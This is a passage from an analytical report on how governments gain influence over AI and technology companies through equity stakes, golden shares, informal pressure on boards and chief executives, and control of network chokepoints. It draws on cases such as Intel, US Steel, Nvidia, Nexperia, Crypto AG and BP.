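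Anthropic still kept its two restrictions, although it estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defense-related revenue by 50% to 100% and cost it several billion dollars in 2026. It could afford to because most of its customers were outside defense. A company that depends on the Pentagon for most of its income, or that competitors could easily replace, would find it much harder to refuse.

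Excluding a company from Pentagon contracts is also a poor way to make it abandon customers abroad, because losing the contracts gives it more reason to keep its foreign customers. The Defense Production Act would interrupt service to those customers only as a side effect of putting military orders first. When the Trump administration wanted to cut off foreign users in June 2026, it used export controls.

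## Does buying a stake give a government control?

Buying shares can give a government control of an AI company, because shareholders elect the company's directors, who appoint its managers. But in its largest deal so far, with Intel, the US government gave up nearly all the rights that owners use to run a company. Its influence over Intel comes mainly from powers it had before it owned any shares.

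### What has been proposed and what has been agreed

*US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that White House officials had been talking to OpenAI's Sam Altman about a public stake for more than a year before Trump confirmed the idea in June 2026. Trump told reporters that the public could become "a partner with the companies", but gave no size or terms. In July, the Financial Times reported that Altman had suggested every leading American developer give 5% of its equity to a fund modeled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil money (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*). The government would pay nothing for the shares. OpenAI's 5% would be worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion.

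Trump's cabinet had already disagreed about where any shares should go. Semafor reported in June that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use them to seed Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, while most AI companies wanted neither option.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own a much larger stake and to vote its shares. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would make companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales hand over half their equity to a public fund as a one-time tax. A summary of the bill estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a list supplied by Congress, and they would vote the shares to block harmful decisions.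 In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, an op-ed on his Senate website, Sanders also asked for equal representation on each company's board.

Anthropic has supported the general idea of sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI. But in July a source told Reuters that the company and the White House had not discussed a government stake in Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

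By early December 2026, no frontier AI company had announced an agreement to give the government shares. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Trump ruled out nationalizing the AI labs but said of taking stakes in them, "I might". In November he said it was probably not too late to take a stake in Nvidia. The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* points out that it is unclear how the government would do this, because it got its Intel shares in exchange for grants and has given Nvidia no equivalent funding. OpenAI's offer would avoid this problem because the shares would be a gift.

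Roll Call (2026) judged that Sanders's bill had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump could still veto the bill.

Even outside AI, the government has announced more stakes than it has acquired. The Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* counted deals with 41 companies as of December. Only 15 of the deals had closed, another four had closed in part, and the other 22 had only been announced. The Senate's defense bill would let the Pentagon buy stakes through 2037 in suppliers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries, a list that does not include AI developers.

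### The rights that matter

The right to elect and remove directors matters most for control, because directors can replace the managers. Companies can separate this right from a claim on profits. In 2023 Anthropic created a special class of shares for a trust that helps choose its directors, and *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) notes that those shares carry only a very small financial claim. A government could ask for the same arrangement, or it could accept a large share of the profits with no votes.

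A single board seat gives much less power than a majority of seats, because the other directors can outvote its holder. It does give access to the company's plans before outsiders hear of them, though some investors get similar information by contract, without a seat. A veto lets its holder block decisions on an agreed list, but not make the company act. However, the holder can trade its consent to one decision for a concession on another.

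A government that owns shares in a company also regulates it and may be one of its largest customers, which gives it influence that ordinary shareholders lack. This makes it hard to tell what the stake itself achieves. When managers give way to the government, they may be worried about losing export licenses and contracts rather than about how it will vote its shares.

### Three stakes in OpenAI

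Suppose the US government wants OpenAI to stop supplying a hospital network abroad, but OpenAI's managers want to keep the customer. This section compares three stakes the government might hold. Their terms are invented, except for the size of the first.

With 5% of the shares and no votes, the government would have no say in the decision. It would have to use some other power, such as an export order.

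A government that held 10% of the shares and promised to vote with the board would strengthen the managers. If every shareholder votes, shareholders who want to replace the directors need more than 50 votes out of 100. The government has committed its 10 to the board, so they must win more than 50 of the other 90, or about 56%. Without the government's stake, they would need only a bare majority.

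A golden share might carry a veto over new foreign contracts and new data centers. The government could then stop OpenAI from renewing the hospital contract. It could not order the company to cancel the contract early, but it could refuse to approve a data center until OpenAI did so.

| | 5%, no votes | 10%, voted with the board | Golden share with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the stake | $42.6 billion | $85.2 billion | Close to zero |
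| Can the government block a new foreign contract? | No | No | Yes, if the veto covers it |
| Can it order the company to cancel one? | No | No | No, but it can bargain |
| What it loses if OpenAI's value falls 10% | $4.3 billion | $8.5 billion | Close to zero |

The golden share in this example costs the government almost nothing and gives it a good deal of control, while the most valuable stake gives it no control over the contract. So the percentage in a headline is a poor guide to how much power a government has gained.

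Sanders's proposed 50% stake would bring both money and control. A shareholder with exactly half the votes can block any proposal but cannot pass one if everybody else votes against it. In practice, some shareholders never vote. If a tenth of the other shares went unvoted, the commission would cast 50 of every 95 votes and could normally elect the whole board. A president's control over the company would then depend largely on whether the president could fire the commissioners.

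### Intel

The Intel deal is close to the 10% example. The government got a 9.9% stake in exchange for $8.9 billion in funding it had awarded Intel but not yet paid. Intel's filing described the holding as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. The government agreed to vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions.

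One term of the deal discourages Intel from selling its chip manufacturing business, though it doesn't forbid a sale. The government received a warrant (a right to buy more shares at a fixed price) for another 5% of Intel at $20 a share. It can use the warrant only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of that business. If that happened while Intel's stock was well above $20, the government could buy shares far below the market price, at the other shareholders' expense.

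The US government's 10% stake in Intel looks more like a result of its influence over the company than a source of it. Trump had demanded the resignation of Intel's CEO, Lip-Bu Tan. By Trump's account, reported in WBHM's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says*, Tan came to the White House "wanting to keep his job" and agreed to the stake. A government that could extract a tenth of a company this way already had a great deal of influence over it.

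Intel warned investors that even the US government's passive stake could harm its business abroad, where it earned 76% of its revenue in 2024. For example, foreign governments might apply their rules on subsidized companies to it. An AI company with many foreign customers would face a similar risk, and a formal promise by the government not to interfere might not reassure those customers.

### US Steel

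The golden share in US Steel gives the president much more specific powers. Trump obtained it in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. US Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, to shift production or jobs abroad, to reduce the investments Nippon promised, and to close certain plants early. The president can also appoint a director. The company's charter gives these powers to Trump by name while he is in office, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments afterwards.

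Trump's intervention over US Steel's plant in Granite City, Illinois, shows that a veto can work as a threat. According to The Wall Street Journal, Lutnick called the company's chief executive in September 2025 and told him that Trump would use the golden share to stop a planned pause in production. The company reversed its decision without a formal veto, so a count of formal vetoes would miss the share's main effect.

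Trump's golden share is the best American evidence that a stake can give a government control. Its rights were specific, and the company changed an operating decision because of them. But Trump got the share because American law let him block a foreign takeover, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is seeking approval for a sale to a foreign company. To get a golden share in either, a president would need to offer something else the company badly wanted, perhaps an export license or a large contract.

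### One percent of ByteDance and Alibaba

China's government has taken similar shares in units of its technology companies. In 2021 an entity linked to its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, bought 1% of a main domestic unit of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, for about 2 million yuan (roughly $300,000). The stake let the entity appoint one of the unit's three directors, and it chose an official from the regulator. The Financial Times later reported that the share's terms gave this director a say over strategy, mergers and senior appointments, as well as authority over content. In January 2023 another entity linked to the regulator took 1% of an Alibaba media unit in Guangzhou and put a director on its board.

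Little is known about how these directors have used their powers. No public record shows either one casting a decisive vote, though a director who can object before a meeting may never need to cast one. The stakes are also in units that run media businesses, so they are weak evidence about control over the companies' AI models.

Beijing could discipline these companies without the shares. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock offering of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. A board seat probably adds routine access, which lets an official see a plan early and ask for changes privately. A regulator outside the company may not learn of the plan until it is public, and then has to punish the company publicly.

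### A majority owner that could not get its way

In 1914 the Royal Navy was converting its ships from coal to oil, of which Britain produced little. Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, persuaded Parliament to spend £2.2 million on just over half of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, which later became BP. The government could appoint two directors with a veto over any decision. In a letter to the company, the Treasury promised to use the veto only on matters such as foreign and military policy, the navy's supplies and changes to the company's status, and to leave ordinary business to the managers. The navy signed a separate long-term contract for fuel.

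The two directors apparently never used their veto formally. The government did not control the company very closely, and its majority stake did not make the company follow its foreign policy. By 1950 British and American officials thought the company should offer Iran better terms, but its chairman, Sir William Fraser, resisted until it was too late. Iran nationalized the company's oil in 1951, and Britain faced a major diplomatic crisis.

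The clearest test came during the oil embargo of 1973, when Britain still owned about half of BP. Prime Minister Edward Heath asked BP and Shell to spare Britain from the cuts they were making everywhere else. Sir Eric Drake, BP's chairman, refused to favor Britain over the company's other customers. In *The Prize*, a history of the oil industry, Daniel Yergin recounts that Drake asked for the instruction in writing, so that BP could tell other countries it had no choice. Heath would not put the instruction in writing. Parliament passed emergency powers over fuel that December.

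A government might one day ask an AI company to do much the same thing Heath asked of BP, which was to put the home country first when supply is short. Owning half the shares did not get Heath what he wanted. A law might have, and it would also have given BP an excuse to offer its foreign customers. The comparison is imperfect because the British government had a long tradition of leaving BP alone, and a president with fewer scruples might have replaced Drake. But it suggests that a government can own a large part of a company and still need legal authority to direct it in an emergency.

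### Crypto AG

Intelligence agencies got much more from owning Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to foreign governments. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it for $5.75 million through a foundation in Liechtenstein. American code breakers helped design machines whose messages they could read, and customers including Iran bought them. Crypto sold to more than 120 countries. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the details in 2020, drawing on the agencies' own histories.

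The agencies owned all of Crypto, so they had no minority shareholders to answer to, and they needed only a few managers to know the truth. They still did not fully control the engineers. In 1977 American eavesdroppers found they could no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages. Peter Frutiger, an engineer who had traveled to Damascus to deal with complaints, had apparently fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines on his own initiative. Crypto's chief executive, who knew about the secret owners, fired him.

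Secrecy mattered as much as the number of shares. Governments bought the machines because they thought they were dealing with a neutral Swiss firm. The Soviet Union and China suspected its Western connections and never became customers. If the US government openly took shares in OpenAI, other states would have the same reason to be suspicious, even if the government never asked the company to do anything.

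Boris Hagelin, the founder of Crypto AG, had already been restricting his sales of secure machines under an arrangement with American intelligence since the 1950s when the CIA and West German intelligence bought the company. They bought it partly because he was getting old and they could not count on his successors to cooperate. A government might want to own an AI company for the same reason, to keep its help after a cooperative chief executive leaves.

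### When the regulator owns shares

Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) observes that shares in OpenAI would give the government "a vested interest" in deciding whether to limit a model's release. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares the government to a referee with a stake in the teams. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asks who would get a Pentagon contract if the Pentagon owned stock in one supplier and a competitor offered a better price.

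The temptation grows with the size of the stake. OpenAI's 5% would be worth about $125 for each American. A safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost each of them about $12.50, which few voters would notice. The same fall across the companies in Sanders's $7 trillion fund would cost $700 billion, or about $2,000 a person, and could reduce an annual check that people had come to expect. So Sanders's bill would give the public the most power to restrain AI companies, but also the strongest financial reason not to use it. The commissioners would have to promote both public safety and financial solvency.

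The US government already has a financial interest in every profitable company because it taxes profits at 21%. If an AI company made $10 billion in taxable profit, the government would collect up to $2.1 billion in tax. A passive 5% stake would give it a share of the remaining profit worth about $0.4 billion, which adds less than a fifth to its existing interest. The stake is more visible than the tax, though, because the stock price changes daily and a president can take credit when it rises. Trump told TIME that the Intel stake had made the government about "$60 billion".

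Owning shares would give a government a reason to care about an AI company's profits, including profits from products that put other people at risk. Supporters of a stake could say that it also gives the government a reason to prevent disasters, since a disaster would destroy the value of its shares, but a government would suffer from a disaster whether or not it owned shares. Altman's plan would at least reduce favoritism between developers if each gave the same percentage, but it would not make the government neutral between the AI industry and everyone else.

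The government might also feel obliged to rescue a company in which the public owned shares. Fortune (2026) called a stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". That seems unfair to Altman's proposal, because the government would receive the shares without paying for them. But once millions of people had the shares in their accounts, a president would find it much harder to let the company fail. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, but a later Congress could vote for one separately.

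A government can have a stronger conflict of interest from taking a share of a company's revenue than from owning its stock. Trump required 15% of Nvidia's revenue from selling its H20 chip to China as a condition for lifting the ban on the chip, according to Ruwitch (2025), *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip*. On $1 billion in sales, the government would receive $150 million. If half of that $1 billion were profit, a 5% owner's claim would be worth $25 million. Officials are supposed to decide whether to license the sales on security grounds, but the government earns this money only if they approve. In January 2026 the Commerce Department wrote a similar condition into its licensing rules for other AI chips bound for China, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*.

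## Can a government decide who runs the company?

A government can influence who runs a company without owning any of it. The directors may give way if officials could hurt the company or offer it something that only a government has. This has happened, or nearly happened, at five technology companies since 2011. The cases are easiest to compare by what the government wanted, its formal power, what it did, and who ran the company afterwards.

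### Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia

In early November 2026, news organizations reported that Jensen Huang, who cofounded Nvidia and had led it for 33 years, had had an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under criminal investigation over the possible smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang admitted the relationship but has testified that he did not believe she was a spy. China denies that she was a spy, Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department said on November 12 that it had reached no conclusion about her.

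Trump phoned Huang that week and urged him to resist being removed, according to a New York Times report summarized in The New Republic's *Trump Scrambles to Control Nvidia Leadership as Scandal Balloons*. Huang resigned anyway, and Nvidia announced it on November 12. Trump then proposed Tim Cook, the former head of Apple, as the only man for the job, according to The Korea Times' *Trump says ex Apple CEO Cook is 'a legend,' should replace Huang* (2026). Cook did not get the job. On November 16 Trump said he "would certainly not mind" if Huang came back. Huang offered to return the next day, but the board's chairman, Harvey Jones, said it did "not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO", according to WPXI's *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid*. Up to that point, the president's wishes seem to have had little effect on who ran Nvidia.

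The White House tried much harder over the following weekend. Korea JoongAng Daily's *'I made the deal'*, drawing on the New York Times, reported that Vice President JD Vance helped reassure the directors at Trump's request. Huang later testified that Vance had phoned him to offer the board the administration's assurances, and that he had relayed the offer (KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026)). Semafor reported that Trump had dialed into a board meeting, though Trump would say only that he was "represented" there. The directors voted unanimously on November 22 to reinstate Huang and announced it the next morning. The Associated Press reported that Trump told CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." Huang denies that the president pressured the board.

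Trump had no formal power over the appointment. Only the directors can appoint a chief executive under Nvidia's bylaws, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Joins 130,000 Petition Signers Demanding Jensen Huang Return*. The government owned no stake in the company, but it controlled Nvidia's export licenses, and the directors would have known that without being told. There is no public evidence that an official threatened to withhold a license.

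The board also needed the administration's assurance that Huang posed no national security risk. Nvidia said it was confident of this because of what senior officials had told it. Lawyers working for the board could read Huang's emails, but they could not see everything the intelligence agencies knew about Alice Huang. So only the government could settle the board's main worry about rehiring him, and the directors could do little to check its answer. Trump said the assurance covered "everything we know", and that he had not explicitly promised that Huang would escape indictment.

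The same method could remove an executive. If officials privately told an AI company's board that its chief executive was a security risk, the directors would find it hard to keep that person, even if they never saw the evidence.

### The share price, the staff and the president

Many people besides Trump wanted Huang back. By the morning of November 16, an online petition claimed more than 172,000 signatures, including 8,583 from people who said they worked at Nvidia, about a fifth of its staff, according to The Financial Express' *'Bring Jensen back'*. Nobody had verified the names. Two investment firms, Altimeter and Atreides, had also asked the directors to consider his return, but they wanted a slow decision, and they held only about $2.1 billion of a company worth trillions. The board still turned Huang down on November 17.

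Between the board's refusal and its vote, the White House began lobbying in earnest and US stocks had one of their worst weeks since the 2008 financial crisis. By the end of that week, Nvidia had lost nearly half its value since early October, although investors were also worried about AI spending and the Democrats' midterm victory. Lucian Bebchuk, who studies corporate governance at Harvard, told Boyle, Green and Trentmann in *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or powerful backers* that the directors had faced pressure from both the falling share price and the president.

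The timing makes it impossible to fully separate Trump's influence on Nvidia's board from the market's. Trump's account suggests that he needed market pressure to persuade the board. He said it was "a lot easier to convince" than it had been a week and a half earlier, according to Outlook India's *'I Convinced Nvidia Board'*. Boards can also reverse their decisions without pressure from a president. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, and he was back within five days after nearly all the employees threatened to leave.

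OpenAI's directors, however, did not have to worry about a suspected spy. Most likely, the fall in the share price made Nvidia's directors want Huang back, and the government's assurance gave them a way to justify it. Without it, they would have found it very hard to explain to Congress why they had changed their minds in five days while their own investigation was still open.

It is also hard to say what "the government" wanted. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called for a "dramatic shakeup" and a chief executive from outside Nvidia, according to NDTV Profit's *Bessent Says Nvidia Needs 'Dramatic Shakeup' With Huang Out*. Leaders of both parties in Congress were investigating the company. Trump, Vance and a small circle around them decided to press for Huang. Trump said he feared that China might hire Huang to run Huawei, its leading maker of AI chips. He said the stock market had "probably"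 influenced him too.

Trump also had a financial interest. The Washington Post estimated that he held between $13 million and $62 million of Nvidia stock at the end of August, according to Truthout's *Huang Claims He Wasn't Aware Trump Had Tens of Millions Invested*, and the shares rose 31% on the day Huang returned. The White House says Trump does not manage his own investments. His holdings don't prove that he acted for money, but they show why a president's influence through private phone calls is a poor substitute for control by an elected government as a whole.

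The Korea Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* (2026) reported that Huang testified he did not believe Trump expected anything in return. No Nvidia decision since then clearly looks like a return favor. But the White House did give him guidance on his testimony to Congress, including a reminder to be "thoughtful", according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). The directors may have lost more than Huang gained, since a person familiar with the company's leadership told Boyle and colleagues that the directors could be vulnerable if he decided to retaliate.

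The president had helped Huang get his job back, but in early December it was still uncertain whether he would keep it. The independent directors had not finished their investigation, Nvidia had delayed its quarterly filings after finding weaknesses in its financial controls, and an analyst quoted in CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* said lawmakers were casting doubt on how long his reinstatement would last.

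### Lip-Bu Tan at Intel

Trump had tried to remove Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, the year before. On August 7, 2025, he posted that Tan was "highly CONFLICTED and must resign, immediately". *Trump calls on Intel CEO to resign* (Jaramillo, 2025) reported that Senator Tom Cotton had just written to Intel's chairman about Tan's investments in China. Reuters had found in April that Tan and his funds had invested in hundreds of Chinese companies, some with ties to China's military.

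The president had no right to dismiss Tan, just as he had none to reinstate Huang. But Intel was still receiving federal grants, and its shares fell nearly 5% in early trading after the post. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, the computer maker Michael Dell and Jensen Huang vouched for Tan to Trump or his aides, according to Semafor's *At Intel and beyond, CEOs find success going direct to President Trump*. Tan met Trump at the White House on August 11. Trump then praised his "amazing story", according to Puck's *Trump's Intel intervention explained*, and dropped the demand. Tan kept his job, and within two weeks Intel had agreed to give the government a stake in the company.

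The threat did not remove Tan, but if Trump wanted a concession, it worked very quickly. One meeting could not undo years of investments in China, so either Tan's explanation satisfied Trump or the conflict had mattered less to Trump than the post suggested.

Threatening an executive personally has an advantage over threatening the company, because the executive may save his own job by giving up something that belongs to the shareholders. James McRitchie, an activist who owns Intel stock, said it would set a bad precedent if a president could take a tenth of a company "by threatening the CEO" (Quartz's *Scott Bessent rules out a U.S. stake in Nvidia after Intel deal*). Intel's directors could in principle have refused the deal, but a board that has just watched the president turn on its chief executive and then relent has a strong reason to approve whatever pleased him.

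### Nexperia and the factory in Dongguan

The Dutch government used law much more openly at Nexperia, a Nijmegen chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes simple components such as diodes and transistors, which often cost only a few cents each, but a car needs hundreds of them. Nexperia's chief executive was Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder.

On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law meant to keep essential goods available in an emergency. No minister had used it before. Karremans said he feared that Nexperia's technology and production would leave Europe. For a year, the order let him block or reverse company decisions, such as moving equipment abroad or dismissing executives. It did not transfer ownership or name a new chief executive.

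On October 1 several of Nexperia's European managers asked the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that hears disputes about how companies are run, to intervene. They alleged that Zhang had made Nexperia order up to $200 million of silicon wafers from another company he owned, when Nexperia needed less than half that, and had stripped Nexperia's finance staff of their authority over its bank accounts. Wingtech denied wrongdoing. The court suspended Zhang the same day and, after a hearing, put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under a trustee's management. Nexperia's finance chief, Stefan Tilger, became interim chief executive.

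The United States had also wanted Zhang gone. It had placed Wingtech on a trade blacklist in December 2024 and was preparing to extend the restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Court documents showed that US officials had told the Dutch in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive to get an exemption. The US published the wider rule on September 29, a day before Karremans acted. Karremans denied acting on American instructions, and the managers' complaints were serious enough to explain the suspension on their own. Still, the US had given the Dutch government a reason to care who ran Nexperia.

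China retaliated on October 4 by barring Nexperia's Chinese unit from exporting finished components. The ban disrupted supply because Nexperia sent about 70% of the chips it made in Europe to China, mainly to a factory in Dongguan, for packaging and testing. Carmakers could not quickly replace the parts, since each substitute has to pass safety tests. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and reduced output in the United States and Canada, and other manufacturers warned of stoppages.

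After Trump met Xi Jinping on October 30, China began to allow exports for civilian use, and Karremans suspended his order on November 19. Zhang did not get his job back, because the court's measures were separate from that order. In February 2026 the court ordered a formal investigation of Nexperia and kept Zhang suspended while it was under way.

By then the company had split in practice. The Chinese unit had told its employees to ignore instructions from the head office in Nijmegen, and the head office had stopped sending the unit wafers. So Dutch authorities could decide who ran the head office but not who ran the factory in Dongguan. A government that replaces the head of an AI company could face the same problem with data centers abroad if a foreign state can order the local staff to stop cooperating.

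### How Jack Ma and Pavel Durov lost control

In a speech in October 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, accused China's banks of a "pawnshop mentality" and its regulators of stifling innovation. Ma held no executive post at Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, but he controlled more than half of its votes through agreements with other shareholders. Regulators summoned him and, the next day, stopped Ant's stock offering, which would have been the largest in history. In April 2021 they ordered Ant to restructure under closer supervision by the central bank.

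The authorities never publicly ordered Ma to give up control of Ant, but in January 2023 the company announced that he would, with his share of the votes falling from about 53% to about 6%. Ant said the change would make its governance more transparent. It also delayed any new stock offering, because China's exchanges require a waiting period after a company changes control, so it's unlikely that the timing was chosen for purely commercial reasons. Eric Jing, a longtime colleague of Ma's, remained chairman, so the government had ended Ma's control without publicly installing a successor of its own.

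Pavel Durov lost control of VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, partly because other people bought its shares. In December 2011 Russia's security service, the FSB, asked him to shut down groups organizing protests against a disputed election, and he refused. In April 2013 an investment firm called United Capital Partners bought 48% of the company from Durov's cofounders. Durov said that later that year the FSB demanded personal data on the organizers of Ukrainian protest groups, and that he refused again. By January 2014 he had sold his own 12% to Ivan Tavrin, a business partner of the billionaire Alisher Usmanov, whose company Mail.ru already owned much of the rest. In April VKontakte announced that Durov was no longer chief executive, and he left Russia.

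Durov said he lost the company because he would not obey the security services. United Capital Partners denied acting for the Kremlin and accused him of neglecting VKontakte for Telegram, the messaging service he started in 2013. Both accounts could be partly true, but the company's later history makes Durov's more believable. In 2021 companies linked to the state gas producer Gazprom took control of VKontakte's parent company, and the son of a senior Kremlin official became its chief executive.

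The Russian authorities got the company, but Durov kept Telegram and some of VKontakte's best engineers. Losing such people could do much more harm to an AI company, where only a few researchers may understand the most important training methods.

### Former officials on the board

A government might gain influence more quietly if its former officials sit on the boards of AI companies. In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone to its board and to the board committee that oversees safety and security. Nakasone, a retired general, had left the National Security Agency (NSA) four months earlier after leading it for nearly six years. OpenAI said it wanted his knowledge of cybersecurity, but Edward Snowden, the former contractor who exposed NSA surveillance programs, told people never to trust the company.

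As a director, Nakasone owes his legal duties to OpenAI, and the government cannot vote him off the board. But he knows the officials the company deals with and may share their view of a threat. If he holds a security clearance, agencies could brief him on matters that other directors cannot hear about. His colleagues would then have to rely on his judgment, much as Nvidia's directors relied on the government's judgment.

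The government has one unusual form of leverage over a retired general, because it pays his pension and military law still applies to him. In November 2025, the Pentagon threatened to recall Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, for a court-martial over a video reminding troops that they could refuse illegal orders. In February 2026, a federal judge blocked the Pentagon's attempt to punish him. Nobody has suggested that the Pentagon used this power on Nakasone.

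Companies may gain more from these appointments than governments do, since a former official can explain how an agency makes decisions and get a meeting with its leaders. The benefit is unreliable, though. In February 2026 Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a White House deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term, to its board. Two weeks later Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

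A former official can also attract hostility from a later administration. In September 2025 Trump demanded that Microsoft fire Lisa Monaco, its president of global affairs, who had been deputy attorney general under President Biden. Microsoft did not fire her in the months that followed. There is no publicly known case of a former official persuading a board to put the government's wishes ahead of the company's interests, which would be evidence that the official had given the government control. But boards rarely publish how their members voted.

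### When informal pressure works

| Company | What the government wanted | Formal power over the post | What it did | Who ran the company afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2026 | Huang's return | None | Lobbied the directors and vouched for him on security | Huang |
| Intel, 2025 | Tan's resignation, at first | None | Demanded it publicly, then met him | Tan |
| Nexperia, 2025–26 | To keep technology and production in Europe | A veto over company decisions; a court could suspend directors | Issued an order; the court suspended Zhang at the managers' request | An interim chief executive in Nijmegen; local managers in China |
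| Ant Group, 2020–23 | Closer control of Ant's financial business | None publicly used, but broad power over finance | Stopped its stock offering and ordered it to restructure | Ma's former colleagues |
| VKontakte, 2011–14 | User data and the closing of protest groups | None publicly used | Pressed Durov while other investors bought the company | Managers chosen by the new owners |

In the American cases, the president succeeded only when other powerful people wanted the same result. At Nvidia, Trump wanted what Huang, many employees and some investors wanted. At Intel, he dropped a demand that the company's allies opposed. His one attempt to name an outsider, Tim Cook, failed. Influence that depends on such support is much weaker than the power to choose a chief executive, but it may be enough for a president who can reassure or frighten a divided board at the right moment.

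Informal pressure also works best when a company needs something soon. Nvidia's board needed an assurance about security, Intel needed its grants, and Ant needed permission to sell shares. In each case, the officials could wait more easily than the company could.

Karremans had to issue a written order, and the Amsterdam court had to give reasons that Wingtech could challenge. By contrast, nobody has published a full record of what Trump or Vance told Nvidia's directors. The presidential historian Tevi Troy, quoted by Boyle and colleagues, expects Trump to court executives more once Democrats control Congress, because a president can do that without Congress. These cases may also misrepresent how often such pressure succeeds, because a chief executive who resigns quietly after a call from an official will not appear in a list of public disputes.

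None of the five companies is a frontier AI laboratory, and no state is publicly known to have removed the head of one. Dario Amodei was still running Anthropic at the end of November 2026, nine months after Trump ordered agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic earned most of its money from other customers, and its researchers could easily have found other jobs. A president who wanted Amodei gone would have to persuade the directors that keeping him would harm Anthropic more than losing him and the people who might leave with him.

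## Does control of a company give leverage over other states?

A government that can direct an AI company can cut off the company's foreign customers. Whether another state will give anything up to avoid that depends on how much it would lose and how quickly it could find a replacement. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could take the most advanced American models away from foreign users within hours. There is no public evidence that it asked any state for anything in return.

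### Watching a network and closing it

Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that new users of a network usually join the hub that everyone else already uses, so a few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic. Banks, for example, send each other payment instructions through SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels. About 500 firms used it in 1977, and some 11,000 did by 2016. The banks built SWIFT to send messages quickly and securely, but governments could also use it against other countries' banks.

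A government with authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the *panopticon effect*, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury secretly obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorists' money. Such a government may also be able to stop others from using the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the *chokepoint effect*. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European Union sanctions.

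A government can achieve either effect only if the hub is on its territory or within reach of its law, and if its domestic institutions let it use this authority. It may be able to achieve one effect but not the other. In 2019, Farrell and Newman thought the United States could make American internet companies hand over information but had no legal means to make them cut off another country.

Each power also depends on the target. Surveillance works only while the target keeps using the hub, ideally without suspecting anything, as Crypto AG's customers did. A cut-off works only if the target has no alternative. Farrell and Newman therefore exclude commodities with many sellers from their theory.

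As a source of leverage, AI models fall somewhere between SWIFT and a commodity. Only a few companies, most of them American, train the best models. But a hospital can change its AI supplier without waiting for other hospitals to do the same, while a bank has to use the same messaging system as other banks. A cut-off should therefore be less powerful in AI than in finance.

Surveillance might be more useful, because an official who asks a model to improve a negotiating position may reveal what his government would accept. Anthropic requires customer data for its Fable 5 model to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. The CLOUD Act of 2018 allows American authorities with a warrant to obtain data that a US company stores abroad. Nobody has shown that the US government has used prompts to spy on another government. A foreign ministry could avoid the risk by running an open model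 (one whose weights anyone can download) on its own computers.

### Britain's telegraph cables

In 1914 British companies owned more than half of the world's undersea telegraph cables. The companies were private, but many had accepted subsidies on terms that let the government take over their lines in an emergency. Britain declared war on Germany on the night of August 4. Within hours a British ship, the *Alert*, was cutting Germany's cables in the English Channel. British censors soon controlled much of the traffic on the remaining cables.

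Farrell and Newman cite the historian Heidi Tworek, who argues that Germany developed wireless technology in response to Britain's control of telegraph cables. By 1914 a transmitter at Nauen, near Berlin, could reach the United States. Wireless was an imperfect substitute for cables because anyone with a receiver could listen and Germany's enemies could capture its overseas stations.

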